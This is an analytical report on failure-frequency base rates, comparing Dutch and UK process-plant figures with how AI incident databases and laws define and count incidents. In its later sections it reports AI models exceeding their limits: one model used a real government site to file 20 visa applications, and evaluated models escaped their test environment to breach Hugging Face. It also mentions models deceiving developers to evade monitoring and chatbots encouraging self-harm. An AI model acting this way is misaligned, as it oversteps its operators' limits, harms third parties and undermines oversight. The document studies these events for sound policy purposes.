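The Purple Book supplies only f(default). An assessor who uses it alone for an ordinary vessel sets the other four terms to zero, usually without meaning to.

The omitted terms could well make up most of the total. Bellamy and colleagues found six accidents at major Dutch sites in 2008 and 2009 in which the body of a pipe had failed. Corrosion caused three, fatigue caused one, and excessive temperature or pressure caused the other two. A count that excluded these causes would have been zero. Six pipe failures cannot establish the proportions for vessels, but they make it hard to believe that the excluded causes are a minor correction.

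Taylor (2003), in *Hazardous Materials Release and Accident Frequencies for Process Plant*, tried to work out under which conditions the Purple Book's data apply and offered factors for adjusting them. Dutch assessors cannot use such factors in an official calculation because the regulations prescribe the failure frequencies, so a carefully inspected vessel is given the same failure frequency as a corroding one.

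RIVM has partly put external impact back into the calculation. In 2026 it clarified that assessors should consider a crashing aircraft, a wind turbine or a falling electricity pylon, although it has no approved method for calculating the resulting damage to a tank. Participants at the March meeting warned that this would lead to disputes and to different answers in similar cases. The calculation still excludes sabotage, terrorism and explosions at a neighbouring company. RIVM argues that the chance of a deliberate attack is unsuitable for deciding where people may build, because it is hard to estimate and can change from year to year with the geopolitical situation.

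People could quote AI failure frequencies without their conditions in the same way. For example, a developer might measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions while its safeguards are on. If others quoted that rate for the model in general, they would be assuming that nobody ever switches off or bypasses the safeguards.

### The dispute with the UK regulator

HSE's figure for catastrophic vessel failure is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, twice the Dutch total of 10⁻⁶ for the two large releases. Ale treats that total as the Dutch number, which explains the title of his talk.

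Nussey defended the British figure in a 2006 comparison of the two countries' data. According to Ale, the argument is that HSE does not accept that a company can meet the conditions under which 10⁻⁶ would be right, because vessels corrode and operators make mistakes. Ale adds that HSE had earlier used 10⁻⁵, five times its present value.

Understood this way, the two figures can both be correct. Suppose that a vessel free of the four excluded causes ruptures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per year, and that those causes together add another 10⁻⁶. The Dutch figure would then be correct for the ideal vessel and the British figure for the real one. This is only a possibility, because nobody has measured how much the excluded causes contribute. But assessors apply the number to real vessels, and on that point Nussey has the better argument. Neither side has much evidence on whether the real rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶.

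The available counts cannot distinguish a true rate of 10⁻⁶ per vessel-year from one of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The probability of finding no catastrophic failure in the British LPG survey's 280,000 vessel-years would be 76% at the lower rate and 57% at the higher, so finding none is unsurprising either way. Even in five million vessel-years, the expected number of ruptures would be five at the lower rate and ten at the higher, and chance could hide much of that difference.

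According to Ale, HSE announced a study to obtain better statistics. This became the joint project of Bellamy and colleagues, who reported in 2012 that building the necessary database would take about ten years. In 2017, Ale said that the data behind the 10⁻⁶ figure had been scarce from the start and had not improved in forty years. He still called it "the best guess" and concluded that "for now we are stuck with the number". In March 2026, RIVM presented a programme that includes new work on loading and chemical pipelines, and later on atmospheric tanks, but none on pressure vessels.

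Ale's position is reasonable but incomplete. An assessor has to enter some number, and replacing one weakly supported guess with another would not add knowledge. Because the figure is weakly supported, it should carry a wide margin of uncertainty, which the tables of generic frequencies leave out.

### Seven teams assess one ammonia plant

A European project called ASSURANCE measured how much competent assessors' results can differ. From 1998 to 2001, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. HSE's major-hazards unit, DNV and the Dutch research organisation TNO each supplied one. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to unload. All seven teams received the same documents, could join the same site visit and saw the answers to one another's questions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared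 the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002).

The teams all assessed the same set of accidents, but each used its own methods and sources. Six teams calculated frequencies. The seventh counted how many independent barriers would have to fail, so it produced no frequencies to compare with the others.

The first estimates differed enormously, partly because the teams had assumed different exposures. For one 10-inch pipe, they assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year and another assumed 8,000. The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and asked the teams to recalculate.

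| Accident | First estimates, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | Estimates with agreed exposure, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 |
| A pressurised tank ruptures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 |
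| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

Nearly all the disagreement about the pipe had been over exposure. Agreeing on exposure did not reduce the disagreement about the pressurised tanks, and for the truck's tank the gap between the estimates grew twentyfold because one team raised its estimate.

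The Purple Book's figures apply to vessels like the pressurised tanks. Four of the six teams used a rupture frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per tank, the Purple Book's value for an instantaneous release. One used 6.5 × 10⁻⁶, thirteen times as much. The agreement among the four may not be independent support for the lower value, because teams that drew on the project's list of shared data sources could easily have inherited the same number. The list has 18 entries, including the Purple Book, the COVO study, both Canvey reports, a later edition of IEEE Standard 500 and Smith and Warwick's survey.

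Even teams that used the same source could reach different answers. Two teams took frequencies of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the refrigerated tank from one source because they classified the tank differently. The first classed it as having a protective outer shell, and the second as a "full containment" tank, for which the source gave a frequency fifty times lower.

Estimates for the unloading arm had the widest range because one team considered more causes. It divided the accident into a mechanical break, a truck that moves off too early, a defective flange and a badly made connection. Generic data existed only for the mechanical break, so the analysts had to guess the rest, and their guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic and note that without it the estimates would lie within one to two orders of magnitude. But drivers can pull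 away with the arm attached, and an estimate that omits this cause may look more certain only because it leaves out events nobody has counted.

Nearly all the teams that calculated frequencies did agree on which events were among the most likely, and all of them ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely. In general, the teams differed more about how often accidents happen than about how far the harm would reach.

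The differences affected decisions about land. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area in which an individual's risk of death exceeds one in a million per year, the Dutch limit for new installations. The average radius of that area ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the largest area was about four times the smallest. For a risk of one in 100,000 per year, the radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. Part of this variation came from differences between the teams' models of how ammonia spreads.

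### False precision and the case for a shared number

A number has false precision when it looks more exact than the evidence behind it allows. The Purple Book's 5 × 10⁻⁷ has only one significant digit, but even that implies that 4 and 6 would be worse choices. The ASSURANCE teams, assessing the same plant, disagreed on the power of ten. Asking each team for a margin of error would probably not have solved the problem. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European benchmark on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates.

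The precision of these frequencies matters when a calculated risk is compared with a legal limit. Dutch planning uses a maximum risk of death of 10⁻⁶ per year from each hazardous activity, for an unprotected person who stands outdoors all year. For a site with a single pressure vessel, ignoring small leaks, the Dutch total frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year puts this limit where a major release is certain to kill. HSE's 2 × 10⁻⁶ puts it farther out, where a release kills half of those exposed, and the highest figure from ASSURANCE, 6.5 × 10⁻⁶, puts it where a release kills 15%. Each result is drawn on a map as an exact line that determines where people may build.

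RIVM decided not to add wind strength to its model of how far a broken turbine blade flies, because it had little effect on the results and including it would have suggested false precision. But leaving out this detail does not reduce the uncertainty in the failure frequencies.

The best defence of the prescribed frequencies is that they serve as a convention. The Netherlands standardised its method from the 1990s onwards and eventually wrote the frequencies and the software into its regulations. The reasons RIVM gives are that different consultants should get similar answers for the same site, and that experts should argue about the method once, at national level, rather than in every local permit case. The ASSURANCE results support the first reason, since common assumptions about exposure reduced the disagreement over the 10-inch pipe from a factor of 20,000 to 6. A fixed frequency also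 prevents a company from choosing whichever consultant uses the lowest one.

A conventional failure frequency can be useful for comparing sites even when it is wrong. If the frequency for pressure vessels is four times too low everywhere, a town comparing two sites whose risk comes entirely from such vessels will still identify the more dangerous one. The comparison can fail when the errors differ between types of equipment. Suppose one site has a calculated risk of 4 × 10⁻⁷, all from vessels, and another has 8 × 10⁻⁷, all from pipes. If the pipe frequency is correct and the vessel frequency is four times too low, the first site's actual risk is 16 × 10⁻⁷, twice that of the second.

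RIVM considers the method suitable for drawing planning zones in a uniform way, but not for determining exactly how much a protective measure such as a screen would help. When the software calculates how far the effects of an accident could reach, it ignores scenarios rarer than 10⁻²⁰ per year. RIVM says this cut-off is arbitrary and could as well have been 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁵. The vessel frequencies are easier to mistake for measurements than this cut-off is, because they look just like frequencies that someone has counted.

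Conventions are also slow to change once decisions depend on them. RIVM notes that the ministry does not always require new findings to be used immediately, because they could change planning decisions and even force action on existing buildings. Updated versions of the method can therefore exist alongside the older versions that the law requires.

A regulator of AI could prescribe failure frequencies in the same way and gain the same consistency between assessors. Those frequencies could not serve as base rates, because the regulator could set them without any recorded incidents.

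## What AI incident databases and reporting laws count as an event

Whoever records incidents for a base rate must first decide which events to include, and that decision can greatly change the count. Bain's tests excluded more than half of the UK's offshore leaks from the count. Those tests were possible only because operators had filled in the same fields for most leaks. The people who record AI incidents have less information. Public databases depend on news stories, while laws in California and the European Union (EU) depend on reports that developers file about their own models.

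### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection that human editors maintain. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by some of those editors, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system. Because an allegation is enough, editors don't wait for a court or an investigator to establish what happened. An event can also count when nobody was hurt, as in Incident 8, which concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

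The AI Incident Database (AIID) puts harm that has not yet happened, or that nobody has detected, in a separate category called "issues". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls the same thing a hazard, and the AIID plans to align its category with the OECD's.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to gather and group news articles. Its definition of an incident requires actual harm, but it also publishes monthly figures for hazards. Adding these to the incident figures would count harm that never happened.

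A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), uses similar public reports but selects them by its own method. It includes controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI.

In 2024 the AIID held more than 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 published reports, or about four reports per incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the databases that rely on news contained thousands of incidents by 2026. Adding their counts together would not give the total number of incidents, because these databases all draw on the news and can record the same event.

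The AIID's definition also changes over time. *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that the database has "adaptive criteria" because computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what AI is. Editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. This is sensible for a collection whose subject changes every year, but it makes trends hard to interpret. The jump in reports after HSE changed its definition of an offshore leak was easy to explain because the change happened all at once. Gradual rule changes spread their effect on the count over many years, and nobody can separate that effect from a real increase.

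### How a report becomes an incident

The AIID's editors were partly inspired by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each known software security flaw a shared reference number. It does not list the attacks that exploit those flaws. The AIID similarly aims to make the same kind of incident less likely to happen again. One well-described entry per kind of failure serves that aim, but calculating a failure frequency requires a record of every occurrence.

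Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the two purposes often conflict. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could treat this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. They could not say when it began, because nobody knows exactly when officials introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm. They also could not say when it ended, because some of the families' children went into foster care. Counting incidents per year still requires assigning each one to a year.

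A translation program can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and a chatbot with millions of users will invent facts for many of them even if it rarely does so. The editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants", meaning incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. If they recorded every repeat this way, the number of incidents would be closer to the number of distinct failures.

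In practice the unit differs by type of harm. The AIID has separate entries for several accidents involving the same model of self-driving car, but other entries cover investigations that combine many accidents without enough detail to tell them apart. For disinformation, one entry covers a single fake video of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and others cover entire Russian campaigns. The editors say that journalists often merge separate events into a larger story, so the unit can depend on how a newspaper reported them. A finding that the AIID contains more crashes than translation errors would therefore not show which happens more often.

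Some harms have no individual victims to count. A recommendation algorithm, for example, might spread misinformation or deepen inequality across a society without any one person being able to show an injury. The AIID records these cases, and its editors consider them perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

Outside projects have labeled some of the AIID's entries, which lets researchers select one type of incident. One set of labels, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies the harm and covered 214 incidents in 2024. Another classifies the technical cause and covered 188 that year. Each set covered less than a third of the database, so a researcher who wanted to filter the AIID by cause, as Bain filtered the offshore leaks by hole size, would first have to read and classify most of the entries.

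### Fixing the event before counting

Mengesha and colleagues, one of whom is also an AIID editor, try to solve the problem from the other end. Instead of asking the database to settle on one definition, they have the analyst write a precise question first and then search the database for events that match. Their framework, SORT, has four parts:

- Subject: who or what is at risk.
- Opportunity: what exposes the subject to the harm.
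- Risk event: the harm to count.
- Timeframe: the period over which to count it.

Bain's flange rate already has this form. It is the number of leaks meeting the 2015 criteria (the risk event) per year (the timeframe) among small flanges (the subject) in service on fixed UK platforms (the opportunity). The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the count, so an analyst who writes these definitions down together is less likely to divide events from one population by the exposure of another.

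The framework's test case is the number of conversations per year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot gives a response that encourages the user or fails to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for matches.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harmful conversations in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

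From 2024 to 2025, the harm grew sixfold when counted by entries and at least five-thousandfold when counted by conversations. Both entries from 2024 describe one person's suicide. Of the twelve from 2025, six concern individuals, three describe safety tests, and three are composite stories about large groups, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The composite stories must account for nearly all of the 10,014, because the other nine entries describe single people or tests.

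Whether the safety tests belong in the count is debatable, even though the question looked exact. The question concerns users who seek support, but in these tests researchers elicited the harmful responses.

Mengesha and colleagues use a database to set a lower limit on the harm, and they treat neither figure as the true number. The analyst estimates the total from other sources, but gives no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That rule is stricter than the practice in the process industries, where the ASSURANCE teams entered numbers even for accidents on which they disagreed far more widely. Where estimates are possible, the framework compares two periods and classifies the trend, on the grounds that a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out. The composite stories appeared in 2025 but not in 2024, so any bias they introduced would not cancel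 out in a comparison of those years.

A narrow question also leaves few matching events. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of suicides by teenagers with a chatbot's help. A search for these would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues suggest widening the question when that happens. A wider question matches more events but describes the original group less well. Bain faced the same trade-off with large flanges. SORT makes the trade-off visible, but it cannot restore details that the original news story left out.

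### What California, New York and Illinois require

A law can define in advance what counts as an incident and require companies to report it. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California joined them later that year with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires developers of frontier models, the models that take the most computing power to train, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

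The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three types of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.

The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

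Most of what the AIID collects therefore does not count as an event under California's law. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers the state's politics, reported critics' complaints that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination. The suicides in the SORT test case would probably not count either, because a chatbot giving one person harmful advice is neither a loss of control by its developer nor a catastrophe.

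The text of the statute published by Counsel Stack requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents, and limits only some other duties to large ones. Two secondary sources describe the law more narrowly: Davis Wright Tremaine describes the reporting duty as one for large frontier developers, and CalMatters reported that the law targets only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Anyone calculating incidents per covered company or model needs to use the broader group.

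A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form has to include only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to state how many times the model ran or how many people used it.

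The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The state's register of agency reports lists that due date and no earlier filing under *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so there is no official count yet.

When the first summary appears, three features of the law will limit its use as the numerator of a rate. The office will count incidents it has reviewed since the previous summary, not incidents that happened in a given year. The summary will omit names, so nobody outside the government will be able to match an incident to a particular model and its level of use. The office may also designate a federal reporting rule as an adequate substitute, even if that rule doesn't require companies to report to California, so developers that chose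 the substitute could disappear from the state's figures without having fewer incidents.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking California's reports the way the Shell team checked the largest offshore leaks, by reading operators' descriptions of them. However, a company may be more candid in a report that its competitors and opponents in court cannot read.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that both use essentially California's definition but shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Because their definitions are nearly the same, the three states could eventually produce comparable counts, but those counts would not be independent, since the same few companies will report the same incidents to each state.

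### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has a broader definition. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

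Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to make an event reportable, even if the AI system only contributed to it. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California. DLA Piper notes, however, that the Act leaves many of the terms in its definition vague or undefined. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition also excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

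This definition applies to two separate reporting duties. Article 73 requires reports to national authorities about high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants. Article 55 requires reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, about general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine the reports or publish them.

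Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, the draft guidance on it gives misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction. Such problems are common, so the number of reports would depend mostly on how strictly companies judge whether a problem led to serious harm.

In July 2026 an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so there will probably be few reports under it before those dates. A listed system already on the market before 2 December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless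 someone substantially modifies it, though systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. An analyst would have to leave the exempt systems out of the exposure, as Bain did with drilling rigs.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Orrick's list of its main changes includes no delay to Article 55. The Omnibus also expands the AI Office's work, which will include receiving incident reports about AI systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same company.

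A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet Article 55. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the code's deadlines for a first report.

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
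| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

For the first and third types, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

These reports are much more detailed than California's. They cover nine items, including the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the root cause and any related patterns the developer has noticed. In cases like the Dutch benefits scandal, requiring dates would have forced a decision about when the incident began and ended. But the code lets developers group similar incidents in one report, so there can be fewer reports than incidents. The nine items also don't include how much the AI was used over the period when the incidents happened.

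### Incidents in which a model exceeds its limits

The United States has no general federal law requiring companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by AI. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a company that discovers such behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if no data breach, loss to investors or harm to consumers follows. Publicly traded companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding that they matter to investors, but that rule concerns harm to the company, not the model's conduct.

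In October 2026 three federal agencies published a definition of this behaviour: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. An agent is an AI system that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal. The limits can be policies, technical controls or security measures meant to define the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight.

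A control incident need not cause harm. It can happen in development, in testing or in ordinary use, and may affect nobody outside the company. The agencies contrast it with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target rather than the AI system being the source. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident even if it does not break into any system. An earlier NIST presentation drew a similar line between attacks on AI and harm from its misuse or malfunction, but it put misuse and malfunction in the same category, while the new definition separates them. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies regard the action as instructed, so it does not count as a control incident.

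This separation is useful for estimating rates. The frequency of successful attacks depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try, while the frequency of an agent's uninstructed actions depends more on the agent and its task. Investigators will sometimes struggle to tell the two apart, especially if they cannot reconstruct everything the agent read.

The word "significant" is a weak point in the definition. The agencies leave a common severity scale for future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scores, so two developers with identical agents could record different numbers of incidents. The guidance is also voluntary. However, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that an official is designing a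 process for this.

Hoefer's main example shows that even a clear case can be hard to count. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hoefer considers this very similar to a control incident. It could count as one incident, because a single fault explains all 20 applications, or as 20, because the model crossed the same boundary each time. One is the natural count for preventing a repeat. An analyst calculating failure frequency per model run needs the number of runs in which it happened, which could be 20 or fewer.

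### The Hugging Face event under each definition

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had left their test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. Any record of serious AI incidents from 2026 should include it.

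The event does not have to appear in California's record. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is a defensible reading of SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the law's provision on deceptive models excludes some behaviour during tests. The office added that the law does not make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable, which describes the event by what was attacked. OpenAI also understood it mainly as a security issue at first, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

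In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the event and blamed the breach on a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The state's statistics can therefore omit an event that the state considers serious enough for a lawsuit.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the event reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover it, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents.

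TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, about a different event, raises another difficulty, because the duties in Article 55 begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released. This gap may matter more for a base rate, because if companies test their most capable models for months before release, a record limited to released models leaves out a period in which some of the worst incidents happen.

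The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. For the incident record, though, the uncertainty about the duty to report matters more than the quality of one report. When a company may have reported more than the law requires, the number of reports partly reflects how cautious its lawyers are, and a company with the same models but more reluctance to report would appear safer.

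The table compares the definitions and shows how the Hugging Face event fares under each.

| Record or rule | What counts as an event | Hugging Face event | Deadline | Public access | Collects exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Fits | None | Full | No |
| OECD monitor | Harm in news reports; hazards separately | Fits | None | Full | No |
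| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Fits | None | Full | No |
| SORT | Whatever harm the analyst specifies | Depends on the question | None | Not a record | Analyst estimates it |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception | Below the threshold, officials said | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Annual summary from 2027 | No |
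| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially as in California | Before the law takes effect | 72 hours | No duty to publish | No |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm; disruption of infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | Outside this duty | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | No duty to publish | No |
| EU, general-purpose models | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Reported, though the duty is disputed | 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish | No |
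| NIST, NSA and CISA | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits | Fits | Voluntary | Left to developers | Not part of the definition |

The control incident is the official definition that best fits the event, because it was written for such cases and does not depend on how much damage followed. It is partly luck whether an agent that escapes its test environment goes on to injure somebody, so a definition that requires injury would count fewer of these already rare events. A count of control incidents would reach a usable size sooner. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that mandatory rules also cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. However, most control incidents will be minor, like most offshore leaks, so their overall rate could not stand in for the rate of the dangerous ones.

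Under any of the definitions, the breach would probably be recorded as one event, although Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. The chance that a single agent joins such a breach would be estimated as 700 divided by the number of agents that ran in comparable tests, and the chance that an evaluation ends in a breach as one divided by the number of evaluations. OpenAI could supply both denominators from its own logs, but no reporting rule in the table calls for either.

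Regulators could ask for exposure data without much extra work. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers in California already send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another schedule they set. Developers could add the number of agent runs to these summaries. They may need to be asked, since offshore operators counted their flanges only after HSE asked them to. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California's initial choices, including how it sorts information about incidents, will shape how it manages these risks for years.

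The AIID's definitions page uses aviation as its model and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Airlines could calculate this rate because they knew how far their passengers had flown.

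## How many AI incidents go unrecorded

A record contains only the events that somebody reported. The number of records to expect is

expected records = true rate × exposure × reporting probability.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 2 of every million conversations, people hold 100 million conversations with it in a year, and the record includes 5% of the dangerous answers. The record should then gain 2 × 100 × 0.05 = 10 entries that year. The table shows four ways this number could double the next year.

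| What changes | Dangerous answers per million conversations | Conversations, in millions | Reporting probability | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 100 | 5% | 10 |
| The chatbot becomes more dangerous | 4 | 100 | 5% | 20 |
| People use it more | 2 | 200 | 5% | 20 |
| Reporting improves | 2 | 100 | 10% | 20 |
| The chatbot becomes safer, but use and reporting grow | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

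Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these cases apart, although in the bottom row the chatbot has become twice as safe.

The self-harm case from Mengesha and colleagues resembles the bottom row. Matching AIID entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. From OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated that US users held about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded harmfully in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. Exposure tripled while the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. Entries rose sixfold but harmful conversations rose by only about two thirds, so the number of entries per harmful conversation must have grown 3.6-fold. Even in 2025 there were only three entries per million harmful conversations. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, but even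 if they are off by a factor of ten, nearly all of these conversations went unrecorded.

The reporting probability can change for reasons unrelated to safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite pressures on the AIID: public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger. Staffing could matter too. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a handful of people, all current or former AIID associates, had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most contributors had submitted one. If one of those few stopped submitting, the count could fall even if AI failures were just as common.

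### The AIID against California's collision reports

Driverless cars offer the best test of how well a news-based record tracks real events. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and penalises those that do not. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated these reports as the closest available approximation to the truth and compared them, month by month, with the AIID's entries on autonomous vehicles. They report that the comparison covers 85 months, and their percentages fit that number, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

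The AIID recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, which means the AIID's monthly count accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the DMV's. To allow for delays in news coverage, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. A two-month shift gave the highest correlation, 0.199, which they still could not distinguish from chance. Slow reporting is therefore not the main reason for the mismatch.

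They then sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", according to the level and recent trend of the count, and did this separately for each record. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 of 85. Chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%, given how often each phase occurs in each record. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for complete agreement:

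κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

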